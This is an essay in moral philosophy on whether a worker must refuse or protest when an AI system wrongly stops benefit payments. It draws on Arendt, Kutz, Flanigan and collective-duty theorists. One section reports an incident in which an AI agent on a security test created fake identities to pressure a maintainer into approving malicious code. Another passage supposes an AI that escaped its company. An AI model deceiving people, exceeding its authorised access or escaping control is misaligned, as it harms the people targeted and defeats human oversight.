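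People could lose much of this leverage well before machines do all the work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that workers will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI. If one caseworker with an AI assistant could handle as many letters as 20 without one, three could do the work of an office of 60, and it would hardly matter if the other 57 refused. The loss could be more serious in an army, where soldiers can refuse to fire only if somebody has to ask them to. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether AI systems that control dangerous weapons can leave any room for human disobedience.

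Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this one treat people as onlookers. He argues that Kulveit and his co-authors describe feedback loops that would make matters worse but say little about those that would slow things down, such as organised resistance. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and rioters attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike partly to win rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise.

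Jedlička is probably right that many people would refuse. But he also says that the direct impact of the earlier revolts was often short-lived, and that current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. More importantly, the people in all his examples still had something to withhold or break. Kulveit and colleagues are mainly worried about a later stage, when institutions can carry on without the people who refuse and can use AI to predict unrest and shut it down. Jedlička's examples are better evidence that people will resist before that stage than that their resistance will still work once it is reached.

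Others think people will keep enough power by other means. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, says humans will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and his co-authors also expect elections to continue, but they fear that politicians will increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them, in which case voting might no longer make much difference.

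*thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a reply posted on a forum for AI safety research, accepts that most people could lose their influence. But it finds little reason to think that heads of AI companies and senior officials would lose theirs, unless the AI systems were misaligned, meaning that they pursued aims their developers did not intend. For Lena this is only partly reassuring. If a minister still controls the system, there is at least a person she can refuse to help, and he may worry about scandal even if he doesn't need her labour. But if the system does everything he asks, he doesn't need her signature either.

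### An agent that needed a person's approval

For now, AI systems often need people at particular steps, and one person's refusal can be enough to stop them. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was measuring how well AI agents could solve a cybersecurity problem. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), in 10 of 122 test runs across seven models, agents took unauthorised actions on the open internet that targeted real people and organisations. Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, took 17 of the 19 such actions AISI counted.

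In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. A maintainer, one of the people who look after the project, had to approve the change. The agent created fake identities and used them to pressure the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer recognised that the code was malicious and rejected it.

The maintainer could not harm the agent or switch it off, since it was running on AISI's machines. But the agent could not get its code into the project without approval, which the maintainer could refuse. This is the dependence that Sharp describes, though here it rested on one decision by one person. Refusing would have kept the code out whether or not the maintainer realised that the people asking for approval did not exist.

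AISI urges caution about the incident. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to believe that it had to go beyond its task to solve the problem. AISI does not yet know how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. Its investigation found no evidence of real-world harm, but it says that in several cases human vigilance only narrowly prevented it. It also plans an independent review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. For now, the public must rely mostly on AISI's account, and Scientific American reports that the institute declined its interview requests.

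The maintainer was also in a much stronger position than Lena. Under the project's procedures, the outcome depended on the maintainer's decision, whereas Lena's managers can give her letters to someone else. This advantage may not last. The agent considered continuing under a new identity, so a maintainer may have to refuse more than once. And if a project has an AI reviewer approve code instead, its maintainers will no longer have the chance to refuse.

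### "If I refuse, someone or something else will do it"

Lena's manager may tell her that refusing would be pointless because a colleague will sign the letters instead. Defendants at the postwar trials said much the same. Arendt concedes that this is true of a bureaucracy, where every official is a cog that can be replaced without changing the system. But a court tries a person, and it asks why he became a cog or continued to be one. A man who steals a bicycle is guilty of theft even if someone else would have stolen it an hour later.

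That tells us whom to hold responsible afterwards, but Lena wants to know beforehand what reason she has not to sign if the letter will go out anyway.

Bernard Williams, a British philosopher, discussed a similar choice in 1973. George, a chemist who needs work to support his family, can get a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he turns the job down, it will go to another chemist who has no scruples and will pursue the research with more zeal. If only the consequences matter, George should apparently take the job. Williams thinks this leaves out the important idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, rather than for what other people do.

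Some will object that refusing can make the outcome worse. George's refusal keeps him out of weapons research, but the research goes faster. Lena could have the same problem. Suppose that if she stays to sign the letters, she can hold back 20 that contain obvious mistakes, while the colleague who would replace her would send all 400. If she refuses, 20 more households lose their money because she wanted no part in what happened to the other 380.

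This is the old argument for staying in one's post to prevent worse things, and Arendt distrusts it. She says that people who choose the lesser evil soon forget that they chose an evil. In Germany the measures against Jews became harsher step by step, and at each step people said that refusing to cooperate would only make things worse. This history is a good reason to be suspicious of the argument, but it does not show that staying is always wrong. Arendt allows that staying might have made political sense if the people who stayed had tried to overthrow Hitler early on. Lena can check whether staying makes sense in her own case by counting the letters she holds back. It may well be better for her to stay if she is still stopping 20, but she has lost that justification if she is signing everything by the end of the month.

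Derek Parfit gives a further reason to refuse in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither person changed whether he died, but together they killed him. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. The caseworkers are in a similar position. If Lena alone refuses, a colleague will take over her letters, but if all 60 refuse, no letter will go out.

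This argument is weaker if something else will do the work of those who refuse. Suppose the office can switch within a day to software that posts letters unsigned. Then even 60 refusals would not help the households. Only the managers who would make the switch could have prevented the harm, and Lena is not one of them.

Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that a person is accountable for what a group does when she intentionally takes part in it, even if her own contribution has no effect on the outcome. His argument does not depend on what would happen if everyone refused. His main example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which each airman's contribution to the firestorm was tiny. By this standard, Lena is complicit if she signs the letters as her part of the office's work, even though the software is ready to replace her. She is complicit whether or not an AI can do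 wrong, because her managers chose to use it and she would be taking part in what they are doing.

Kutz's argument holds up best when a machine can replace the person who refuses, but it supports only a pro tanto duty, which other reasons can outweigh. If signing would achieve nothing for the households, Lena ought to refuse unless that would require a very great sacrifice. If signing lets her save 20 of them, that may outweigh her reason not to take part. Once next year's software posts the letters unsigned, she will have no signature to withhold. She will take no part in stopping the payments, but the households will still be unable to pay their rent.

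## The view that protest is called for even when it will change nothing

When Lena has nothing left to withhold, she can still say that what is happening to the 400 households is wrong. But it is not obvious why she should if nobody who could help will listen. Philosophers of self-defence have discussed a more violent version of this problem, in which a victim cannot stop her attacker but can hurt him.

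Helen Frowe, who works on the ethics of self-defence, describes a case in which Eric is raping Fran. He is much stronger than she is, and she breaks his wrist even though nothing she can do will make him stop. Most people would say that she was entitled to. But her act fails the success condition for self-defence, because it has no reasonable chance of averting the attack. Philosophers usually add a necessity condition, which permits only the least harmful way of averting an attack. Her act fails that too, since it can't avert the attack at all. The harm therefore seems pointless, and pointless harm is normally wrong.

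In *Futile Resistance as Protest*, Flanigan (2023) calls this the puzzle of futile resistance. It also arises for groups. In April 1943, Jews in the Warsaw ghetto took up arms against the Germans who were deporting them to Treblinka. They did not expect to win or even survive, and one of their leaders said they were fighting for "three lines in history". If only a prospect of success could justify their shooting, they had no right to shoot, a conclusion hardly anyone can accept.

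Fran doesn't seem to need an excuse, so it doesn't help much to say that she acted wrongly but that nobody should blame her. Pointing out that she deterred other attackers doesn't help much either, because her act would seem just as permissible if nobody ever heard of it.

### Honour, moral standing and protest

Daniel Statman proposed in 2008 that Fran succeeds in defending her honour, even though she cannot protect her body. Eric's attack threatens her honour because he treats her as a mere object. By fighting back, she shows him, herself and anyone who hears about it that she is not a thing to be trodden on. Statman thinks that determined resistance almost always protects honour to some extent, and so meets the success condition.

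Flanigan objects that honour is an odd thing to protect by force. People have fought duels and murdered their relatives over it, and few philosophers would now defend either practice. A person can also lose her honour, so on Statman's account someone who had already lost it might have no right to fight back. Frowe says instead that the victim defends her moral standing, roughly her status as someone who deserves better treatment. But people generally think nobody can lose this status, and it is hard to see how a person could have a right to use violence to protect something she cannot lose.

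Both accounts also have trouble explaining how much force the victim may use. We don't normally think a person may break someone's wrist over an insult, however humiliating. Statman replies that if the victim can't stop the main attack, her force may match that attack, not just the insult, though he admits this is odd. Frowe replies that the insult in a serious attack is itself serious and adds to the seriousness of the attack.

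Flanigan tests Frowe's reply with a man who hates his helpless victim and beats her so badly that she will need a wheelchair for a long time. If the beating scores 100, the contempt it expresses 40, and death 140, neither wrong alone would justify killing him, but on Frowe's account the two together would. Since most assaults express some contempt, Frowe's account would imply that people have always underestimated how much force victims may use in ordinary self-defence. That may be so, but Flanigan sees no independent reason to think it is.

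Hereth (2022), in *Honorable Survivors*, finds a more troubling problem in Statman's view. Suppose Fran had not fought back. If she would have lost her honour, then she ought to have felt ashamed and other people could have respected her less, which is a cruel thing to say about a rape survivor. If she would have kept her honour, then she did not need to break Eric's wrist to protect it, and her act fails the necessity condition. Øverland (2011), in *On Disproportionate Force and Fighting in Vain*, makes a related point. He thinks that a person's attitude to what he faces saves his honour, and that getting in a few futile shots makes no difference.

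This is a strong objection to Statman, but it leaves the puzzle unsolved. If nothing else justifies breaking Eric's wrist, then Fran acted wrongly, and Hereth accepts that this conclusion may also be repugnant. Øverland's own solution is that a culpable attacker has a weaker claim to protection from harm. Flanigan doubts that views of this kind are enough, because even if Eric has no right that Fran not hurt him, Fran still needs a justification for hurting him.

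Flanigan thinks Fran is protesting, not defending anything. By protesting, he means expressing rejection of the wrong done to her. His main example is Frederick Douglass, who fought back against Edward Covey, a man known for breaking the will of slaves. When Covey asked whether he meant to persist in his resistance, Douglass said he did, "come what might". Covey never harmed him again, but Douglass had known that Covey might have him punished or killed. Flanigan thinks Douglass would have been justified in fighting back even if he had lost.

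According to Flanigan, such a protest is justified because it is fitting. A response is fitting when its object merits it, as kindness merits gratitude. He treats fit as a basic idea that we cannot explain by anything deeper, such as good results. A fitting protest must be proportionate to the wrong, directed at whoever is responsible, and adequate. Just as a mumbled "thanks" is not enough when a stranger pulls your child out of a river, saying "no" is not enough for some wrongs. This is why Fran may do more than the minimum needed to convey her rejection.

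An opponent may find this too convenient, because if nothing deeper explains fit, there is little to say to someone who denies that breaking Eric's wrist was fitting. The Warsaw fighters are also a difficult case for Flanigan, because it is hard to express anything to a person by killing him. Flanigan suggests that killing one member of an oppressive organisation might express something to the organisation, but leaves this open. Still, his account has a large advantage over Statman's because it does not imply that Fran would have lost any honour by keeping still.

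A similar dispute concerns hopeless wars. Many philosophers think a country should not fight, even in self-defence, without a reasonable prospect of success. In *Against the Odds*, Lang (2024) admits that this view can look like siding with the bully, since resistance becomes harder to justify as the invader gets stronger. But a government that fights a hopeless war orders its soldiers to die for nothing and also endangers its civilians, whereas Fran puts only herself and Eric at risk. Øverland gives much the same reason for thinking success matters more in war than in private self-defence.

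### When the attacker cannot be harmed

None of these philosophers discusses an attacker that nobody can harm, but we can infer something about that case from what they say. The objection to Fran's act was that it hurt someone to no purpose. If Lena writes a letter telling her managers that the system is wronging 400 households, she hurts nobody. The success and necessity conditions limit what we may do to an attacker, so they do not apply to her letter. She therefore needs no theory of honour to show that she may send it.

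It is easy to show that a person may protest against an AI she cannot harm, but much harder to show that she must. Everyone in the debate about Fran wanted to show that she was permitted to fight back, and hardly anyone thought that she had to. Statman explicitly leaves open whether victims have an obligation to resist.

Most of what Lena might do to protest against the AI is harmless. She can write letters, speak at meetings, or stand outside with a placard in her lunch hour. But some protests harm people. If she smashed a terminal, she would cost the office money without hurting the system, and a blockade or a hunger strike would need its own justification.

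Harmless protest can be worth making even if it is inadequate, just as a man who owes his rescuer more than he could ever repay should still thank her. Flanigan suggests that non-violent resistance to the gravest wrongs is not strictly fitting, because those who practise it often show their attackers undeserved love. He regards it as a permissible act of grace. Where force would have been fitting, a person who can't use it might therefore seem unable to protest adequately. But words are probably adequate in Lena's case, since stopping someone's rent money, though a serious wrong, is much less grave than slavery.

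Since Lena's protest hurts nobody else, critics can object only that it wastes her time or that she would be taking a risk for nothing. *Symbolic protest and calculated silence* (Hill, 1991) describes both sides. Some people think a person must not stand silently by, whatever the consequences. Others think it is foolish to run a risk when nobody will benefit, and suspect the protester of wanting to be, or look, morally pure.

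According to Flanigan, Hill argues that such protests are commendable because of the values they express, and that people have a duty to dissociate themselves from evil. But Lena could dissociate herself from the office by resigning without a word. That duty requires her to protest only if her silence would associate her with what the office is doing. It may well do so while she works there, since a colleague who sees her working and never objecting could reasonably assume that she agrees.

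### Does self-respect require protest?

Around 1900, the Black American leaders Booker T. Washington and W. E. B. Du Bois argued about whether people should protest against wrongs they could not end. Washington accepted that protest sometimes helped. But he thought that people who kept publicizing their mistreatment when they could take no decisive step to end it were relying on other people's sympathy. He thought it more self-respecting to stay silent and wait for an opportunity. Du Bois denied that protest was a plea for sympathy. He thought that people who never openly expressed their outrage would eventually lose their self-respect, however hard they worked against injustice in other ways.

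Boxill (1976), in *Self-Respect and Protest*, takes Du Bois's side and adds that protest lets a person know that she respects herself. A woman who submits to every humiliation out of prudence may wonder, after some years, whether she is still being prudent or has come to believe that she deserves no better. If she then protests when she has nothing to gain, she has some evidence that she does not believe this. Crooked Timber's *Self-respect, justice and black resistance* (2020) makes a similar argument. Oppression can make people doubt that they are anyone's equal, and by fighting back they affirm that they are, even when the evidence suggests that justice is a long way off.

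These are good reasons to protest, but they may not amount to a duty. Flanigan reads Boxill as holding that protest is required, but Boxill's own summary says only that people have reason to protest.

The feminist philosopher Carol Hay does argue that women have a duty to resist sexist oppression. She starts from Kant's idea that each of us must respect our own rational nature. Oppression can damage a woman's ability to reason about what to do, for instance by persuading her that she does not deserve worthwhile goals. Kantians would call the duty to resist it imperfect, meaning that a woman must adopt the aim of resisting but has some choice about when and how. She might confront a harasser or report him. If that would be dangerous or counterproductive, it can be enough to recognise inwardly that she deserves better.

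Smith, in *The Morality of Resisting Oppression*, objects that Hay's duty is hardest on the women with the least power. Suppose six builders wolf-whistle at a wealthy, well-educated woman in the dark. She can fulfil the duty even if she walks on silently, because she knows that they are treating her badly. A woman whose whole life has taught her that she deserves nothing better cannot recognise the mistreatment. Hay would not blame her, but must still say that she has failed in a duty. Smith replies that she never had the duty, since "ought" implies "can". Smith also thinks that Hay has the direction of the duty wrong, because a Kantian duty of self-respect is about how a woman treats herself, and here the builders have failed to respect someone else.

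Hay accepts that giving victims extra obligations is unfair, but says that "unfair obligations are obligations nonetheless". Smith finds this close to nonsense, because an unfair obligation would be something one both ought to do and should not have to do. She concludes that victims have pro tanto reasons to resist and that we should leave them room to choose how to respond.

Smith and Hay disagree partly about words. Smith uses "duty" only for what a person must do all things considered, so her pro tanto reasons are close to what other philosophers call pro tanto duties. But she and Hay also disagree in substance about the woman who cannot see that anyone is wronging her, and Smith seems to be right about that case.

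Dixon argues in *Self-Respect & The Obligation to Resist Oppression* that inward resistance is never enough. If a person resists only in her own mind, she has no evidence that she values herself properly, so she must also act outwardly. This takes Boxill's point about evidence too far. A prisoner who cannot protest may still know that she respects herself, and even if she does not know it, she has done nothing wrong.

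These arguments are mainly about victims, and in the benefits office case the victims are the households. A father who has lost his rent money may need to protest to remind himself that he is not a cheat. The system has not labelled Lena a cheat, and she could probably keep quiet without losing her self-respect.

Smith also mentions an argument that fits Lena's case better. Some philosophers think that everyone who takes part in an unjust institution has a duty to help correct it, whether or not they are among its victims, because going along with it in silence helps make it seem legitimate. *Protest as Democratic Communicative Resistance against Injustice* contains a similar argument, that under certain conditions people have a duty to protest grave injustices and to disrupt the complicity that comes with silence. On this kind of view, Lena has a duty to protest because she works in the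 office.

### Protesting on behalf of other people

Flanigan holds that fitting acts are more than permitted but less than required. For example, there is something to be said for praising a fine performance, but nobody has a duty to do it. So he does not think that Fran has to fight back. If her silence would wrong anyone, it would wrong only Fran, and she can waive that complaint. But he adds that a person who protests on someone else's behalf can fail to do enough, because she has a duty to that person.

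Lena can't waive the households' complaints for them. Suppose she says at a staff meeting that the stopped payments seem "a bit harsh", then drops the subject when her manager looks at his watch. If one of the claimants later asked what she had said on his behalf, she would have reason to be embarrassed. An adequate protest would state plainly that the office is wrongly stopping these payments, explain how she knows, carry her name, and go to someone responsible. It need not be loud, or so dangerous that only a very brave person would make it. Flanigan accepts that other moral and practical considerations can override any duty to resist.

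The households may also ask Lena not to protest. Their lawyer might want the staff to keep quiet until a court hearing, because a public row would make the ministry less willing to settle. Lena should then keep quiet, because she would be protesting on the households' behalf and they can decide they would rather have a settlement.

However, if a protest can be fitting without being required, then its being fitting can't by itself explain why Lena must protest on others' behalf. Flanigan mentions a duty to the victims but does not say where it comes from. It may come from her part in the institution, as the philosophers Smith mentions would say, or from what a protest would do for the households, even if it does not restore their payments.

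Tena Thau, in a 2023 post on an LSE philosophy blog, notes that a protest can show solidarity with people in a way they find meaningful. A mother who has received an automated letter stopping her rent money may be glad to learn that someone in the office has objected in writing. That is a small benefit, but Lena can provide it without giving up much. The mother gets nothing, though, if the objection goes straight into a locked drawer and she never finds out about it.

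Thau sees much less value in protest that benefits nobody. She was answering Jonathan Parry, who had written about the 2003 London march of 1.5 million people against the invasion of Iraq. The march did not keep Britain out of the war, but Parry thinks it was worthwhile even apart from any good effects. When policymakers say they are acting for the sake of people who oppose the policy, it is valuable for those people to say they oppose it. Otherwise they let themselves become part of the justification for it. Lena's ministry may well say it stopped the payments to protect honest taxpayers. By Parry's argument, Lena has a reason to reply that she is an honest taxpayer and does not want this done for her.

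Thau replies that people boycott companies because boycotts work. She thinks that if we knew in advance that a boycott would make no difference, joining might still feel good but would no longer be morally valuable. She also worries that people who have cleared their consciences will neglect the harder work of ending the harm. She says the marchers' integrity means nothing next to the more than 300,000 deaths in the Iraq war.

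This is a good reason for Lena not to stop at protest. If she spends the afternoon painting a placard when she could have phoned 50 households before their rent is due, she has made the wrong choice. But suppose she has made the calls and done everything else that might help. A minister then visits the office and says he is pleased that all the staff support the new system. Even though she knows that nothing she says will change his mind, it would still seem wrong for her to smile and nod.

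The minister's visit is an unusual case because he has invited her agreement and will take her silence as agreement. If nobody had asked what she thinks or would draw any conclusion from her silence, it would be much less clear that she has a duty to speak. She would still have some reason to speak if Flanigan is right that the wrong calls for protest.

### Can a person protest to a machine?

Flanigan thinks a protest is fitting only if the protester directs it at the person or collective responsible for the wrong. Protesting to no one may be cathartic, but it is not fitting. The wrongdoer does not have to listen, because saying something to a person who ignores you is different from saying it to nobody. In a note, Flanigan suggests that it may be enough if the wrongdoer could listen, and asks what the point would be if they could not. His question is relevant to protest against an AI system,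 though he is not writing about AI.

Flanigan's explanation of why protest is fitting comes from P. F. Strawson's 1962 lecture "Freedom and Resentment". Strawson pointed out that we usually respond to people's attitudes towards us. We resent contempt and are grateful for goodwill, and in doing so we demand that others show us a certain regard. He called this the participant attitude. We take the objective attitude when we see a person as someone to manage or avoid, as we may when he is too young or too ill to be fully responsible. Strawson wrote that we can fight such a person but cannot quarrel with him. Flanigan thinks that people who commit the gravest wrongs take the objective attitude towards victims who deserve the participant one, and that protest is fitting because it rejects this refusal of regard.

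The software in Lena's office processes the households as cases, but it refuses them regard only if it is capable of giving it. If it is a program that adds up earnings and flags anything unusual, it has no more contempt for the households than a flood has for the houses in a valley. Such a program couldn't listen to a protest either, so if Lena typed "this is unjust" into a comments field that it stores and never uses, her protest would reach no one.

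A system built on a language model is harder to classify. It could read Lena's complaint, summarise it accurately and perhaps change its recommendation, so in one sense it could listen. If Cappelen and Dever are right that such systems have beliefs, desires and intentions, it might also have intended to stop the payments. Even then, it may not be someone who owes the households regard. Lena could test it by sending the opposite complaint, that it is far too generous. If it apologises just as warmly both times, the apologies are poor evidence that it understood her protest as a moral demand.

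Flanigan accepts that we sometimes mix the two attitudes, as we do with children, and some AI systems may call for a mixture too. Lena loses very little by telling the system what she thinks of its decisions. But if she tells nobody else, she can't be confident that she has protested to anyone.

The office that operates the system is a much safer target for Lena's protest. Its managers decided to use the software, and they can understand a letter. If they arranged things so that 400 families have no one to ask why their money has stopped, they have treated those families as a caseload to manage, which is just what Strawson's account would lead us to resent. Lena can reject that attitude in a letter to them, even if the software has no attitudes.

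Whether she should protest to the developer depends on what the developer did. If it knew that its software often misread irregular earnings and sold it to benefits offices anyway, she has good reason to protest. If it warned the office about the problem and the office switched off the safeguard, her protest would be misdirected, though the developer might welcome the information.

It is less clear that Lena can appropriately protest to the public. Flanigan says that protesting to fellow citizens about something the police have done is appropriate only if those citizens bear some liability for it. Voters perhaps bear a little liability for what a ministry does, and much less for a software fault nobody told them about. But Lena can tell the public what is happening without accusing them of it. A demonstrator outside the ministry often addresses the minister while hoping that passersby will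 hear. *Protest as Democratic Communicative Resistance against Injustice* holds that those passersby have an obligation to listen.

It is hardest to find someone to protest to when nobody controls the AI. Suppose a system escaped from a company decades ago and has run on machines around the world ever since. The people who let it escape are dead, and the company no longer exists. If the system can't understand moral claims, on Flanigan's account nobody is left to whom a protest would be fitting. People could still warn one another, mourn their losses and keep a record of them. If the system can understand moral claims and is responsible for what it does, people can protest to it directly. It wouldn't matter that they can't harm it, because a wrongdoer doesn't have to be vulnerable to be told that it is doing wrong.

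### Mill's refusal to call a powerful being good

A person can also reject a wrong by refusing to praise it, even when there is no one who could listen. The best example is John Stuart Mill's attack on H. L. Mansel, in his 1865 book about Mansel's teacher, the Scottish philosopher William Hamilton. Mansel had argued that faith obliges us to believe that God is good, although the word "good" has at best analogous meanings for God and for human beings. As Ryan (1979) explains in *Mill on Hamilton's Philosophy*, Mill thought this made it our duty to worship a being whose moral qualities we cannot know, and whose qualities might be very different from anything we call good in one another, and he called this view of religion "profoundly immoral".

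Mill wrote that he would call no being good unless it was good in the sense he meant when he called other people good. A being that was not might have any amount of power over him, but it could not compel him to worship it. If it could sentence him to hell for refusing to call it good, then "to hell I will go".

Mill had no hope of hurting an all-powerful being or changing its mind, and his refusal did not depend on doing either. He argued that if we don't know what "good" means when we apply it to God, being told that God is good teaches us nothing and gives us no more reason to worship him. The threat of hell gives a person a motive to say that God is good, but it is no evidence that he is.

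Lena could use the same argument. Suppose her managers tell her that stopping the payments is fair, but in a sense too complex for caseworkers to understand. If they don't mean what she means when she says that a colleague shared out the holiday shifts fairly, then calling the decisions fair doesn't defend them. Suppose they then ask every caseworker to sign a statement that the system treats claimants fairly. Lena has at least a pro tanto duty not to sign, because she believes the statement is false. That duty doesn't depend on any theory of protest or on whether the statement would make any difference, just as Havel's greengrocer had a reason to take down a sign that hardly anyone read.

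But a duty not to call the system fair is less than a duty to protest against it. Lena could decline to sign and never mention the matter again. Mill's argument also applies only if the AI uses "fair" in a different sense from the usual one. A doctor who tells us that a painful treatment will do us good is using "good" in the usual way, but knows more about medicine than we do. If the AI means the same thing by "fair" as Lena does, and knows something about the 400 claims that she doesn't, she can't answer it with Mill's argument. She would have to find out whether it is right about the claims.

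## The view that the duty is to act with others

When Lena refuses or protests alone, the payments stay stopped. But suppose the system can't run unless at least 21 of the 60 caseworkers countersign its letters. If 40 refuse, it halts, and the office goes back to paying the 400 households. Some philosophers conclude that because the caseworkers can do this together, they have a duty to, and that Lena must do her part and help bring in the others.

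The argument for the no-duty view does not rule out a duty to act with others. Its premise is that Lena cannot stop the AI alone, which would be true even if she and her colleagues could stop it together.

### How a group can do what none of its members can

Schwenkenbecher (2019), in *Collective Moral Obligations*, describes two hikers who find a third trapped under a fallen tree. Lifting the tree takes both of them, and the trapped hiker will probably die if they don't do it. In another of her cases, a man is stuck between a train and a platform, and dozens of commuters push the train until it tilts and he can get out. There are more commuters than the job requires, so no particular one is needed. Lena's office is like the platform, because any 40 of the 60 caseworkers are enough.

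Collins, in *Abilities and Obligations*, argues that a group's ability is more than a list of its members' abilities. A mob can storm a building only if its members act at roughly the same time, and no member can ensure that the others do. The group's ability can also outlast changes in its membership. If a caseworker who would have refused goes on leave and another takes her place, the staff can still halt the system.

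Collins proposes that an unorganised group is able to produce an outcome if each member can do their part in a pattern of behaviour that would robustly secure it. "Robustly" excludes flukes. If 50 philosophers play darts, each can throw towards the bull's-eye, but the group isn't able to hit 50 bull's-eyes, because somebody would nearly always miss. The caseworkers don't need luck, because anyone can leave a letter unsigned.

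On this definition, a group can be able to do something its members don't want to do. Everyone in the world who can touch their nose could do so at four o'clock next Tuesday, and they won't only because they have no reason to. Collins thinks this matters politically, because people often say they can't do something when they merely don't want to. If 50 of Lena's colleagues would rather not get involved, the staff are still able to halt the system. Lena can't make her colleagues willing, but she can ask them.

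### Who has the duty?

In *Collective Obligations*, Wringe imagines that bad weather is bringing down the roof of an office that two people share. One can describe the damage but can't use email. The other can use email but knows nothing about roofs, and email is the only way to reach the person responsible. Wringe thinks the pair has a duty to send a warning before the roof hurts a passer-by. Each must do their part, such as dictating or typing, because the pair has this duty. If they swapped skills, they would swap tasks, but the pair would still have to send the same warning. Wringe concludes that the pair's duty is the more basic one.

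An opponent could say that each of them has a duty to cooperate, and that we need not mention a duty of the pair. Wringe replies that this gets the situation backwards. If two office-mates are under a sagging roof, it would be slightly odd for one to think that she has a problem and must now find someone to help her with it. This is some evidence about how people see such cases, but weaker evidence that the pair itself has the duty.

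Collins denies that large unorganised groups can have duties. The purpose of a duty is to guide decisions, so only something that can make decisions can have one. She argues that even if every human being decided to halt climate change, there would be billions of individual decisions but no decision by humanity, because each person controls only her own. If aliens ordered humanity to halt climate change, each person who heard the order would feel that it went far beyond her powers. So humanity can probably halt climate change but has no duty to, although each of us may have duties because of it. Collins leaves open whether smaller groups can have duties and finds joint duties more plausible for two people; a staff of 60 falls somewhere between two people and humanity.

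Wringe answers that a group can have a duty without already being an agent, so long as it could become one. After 1945, the inhabitants of Germany had no functioning political system, but he finds it plausible that they had a duty to set one up and bring leading Nazis to trial. He also warns that if only organised groups had actual duties, people could reduce their own duties by keeping their group unorganised. The caseworkers, for example, could then avoid a duty to the households by never meeting as a group.

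Collins can avoid that result by giving individuals the duty to organise, which she calls a "collectivization duty". Kahn, in *Injustice and collectivization in world politics*, applies such duties to people who are likely to contribute to structural injustice in the future, and argues that they must act now to prevent it. Lena is in that position, since another batch of letters will arrive tomorrow.

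Schwenkenbecher herself thinks the individuals hold the duty jointly. She explains this by contrasting I-reasoning with we-reasoning. In I-reasoning, a person asks what would be best given what the others will do. A hiker who reasons this way may conclude that she must help only if the other hiker helps. If both conclude this, both can walk on without breaching a duty. In we-reasoning, a person starts from the best thing she and the others could do together and works back to her own part. Schwenkenbecher thinks people have a joint duty when they ought to we-reason.

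In one of Schwenkenbecher's examples, two people sit in separate rooms, each with a red button. A trapped stranger will go free only if both press, and they can't communicate. Surely each ought to press, although neither knows what the other will do. Schwenkenbecher admits that there is no simple rule for when people should we-reason. It depends largely on what each can know about the others. A hiker who has no evidence that she and another hiker could lift the tree together may have no joint duty to do so, but the other hiker can give her one by calling her over and offering to help.

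Lena may be able to create a joint duty in much the same way. Suppose 45 caseworkers privately think the decisions are wrong, but each assumes that the others approve. None of them has good evidence that a joint refusal is possible. Lena can provide some by saying at a staff meeting that she is willing to stop signing.

It is less clear what she owes if the others then say no. According to Schwenkenbecher, a commuter can have a pro tanto duty to push the train even if she knows too few others will. On Wringe's stricter account, a member has a pro tanto duty to do her part if the others are doing theirs, are reasonably likely to, or would be reasonably likely to if she did hers. Her act must also not make success less likely. Aas (2015) argues in *Distributing Collective Obligation* that a member isn't released merely because she reasonably believes the others won't do their parts.

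Wringe seems to be right about the tree. If the other hiker has left, it is pointless to strain against a trunk that one person can't move, though it may still be worth running after him. Lena's case is different because signing would make her complicit even if everyone else signed. She would then lose only one additional reason to refuse, which is that her refusal would help to halt the system.

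The answer may also depend on how well organised the caseworkers are. In *Group duties*, Collins distinguishes three kinds of group. Members of a "combination" share neither goals nor a way of making decisions, and Collins says each should do the best she can given what she believes the others will do. Members of a "coalition" share goals, and each should do their part, presuming that the rest will do theirs. Only a "collective", which can make decisions as a group, has duties of its own, and its members must use their roles to get it to fulfil them.

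Schwenkenbecher objects in *The Epistemology of Group Duties* that what people know matters more than which type of group they belong to. In a single day, the caseworkers could go from being a combination to agreeing that the payments should resume and electing a committee. Whichever account is right, Lena probably ought to talk to her colleagues before deciding that nothing can be done.

Wringe (2025), in *What Can We Do?*, argues that people can fittingly feel a kind of collective regret when they could have formed a group that would have prevented a harm. So if nobody talks and the families lose their homes, regret may be appropriate even though no existing group could have prevented the loss.

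### From a duty to obey to a duty to resist

These accounts explain how people can share a duty, but they mostly assume that there is something the group ought to do. In *A Duty to Resist* (2018), Candice Delmas tries to show why there often is. She argues that the principles political philosophers have offered to explain why citizens should obey the law also require people to resist injustice.

A review on the blog Crooked Timber sets out Delmas's main arguments. Many philosophers think that everyone has a natural duty to support just institutions and to help create them where they don't exist, at least if this doesn't demand too much of them. Delmas infers that when institutions are seriously unjust, people must work to reform or replace them. Other philosophers say that anyone who benefits from a fair scheme of cooperation should do their share. Delmas argues that if the scheme is unfair,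 as an extortion racket is, its beneficiaries should stop profiting from it and help to put things right for the victims.

A third argument starts from the duty to rescue people in danger. Some philosophers think we must obey the state because it protects everybody from the dangers of life without government. Delmas points out that states also leave people in danger, such as migrants in the desert or at sea, and sometimes forbid others to help them. In such cases the duty to rescue is a reason to disobey. Her last argument, from membership and dignity, is that if people are supposed to obey because they belong to a political community, those whom the community treats as less than equal have grounds to resist.

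The duty to support just institutions fits the benefits office best. If it requires Lena to follow the office's rules when the office treats claimants justly, it is hard to see why it would require nothing of her when the office treats them unjustly. The reviewer finds Delmas's view very demanding, though Delmas allows people some choice about when and how to act. Sometimes they have no such choice, as when they witness racial abuse on a bus and could intervene without serious sacrifice or danger.

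In *Clarifying Our Duties to Resist*, Lim accepts that this kind of argument often works, but thinks it fails when the injustice is part of how people understand their principles. His example is Susan B. Anthony, who voted illegally in the 1872 American presidential election. She argued that the Constitution protected the privileges of citizens, and that women were citizens. Today she seems simply to have been asking her country to live up to its own commitment to equality.

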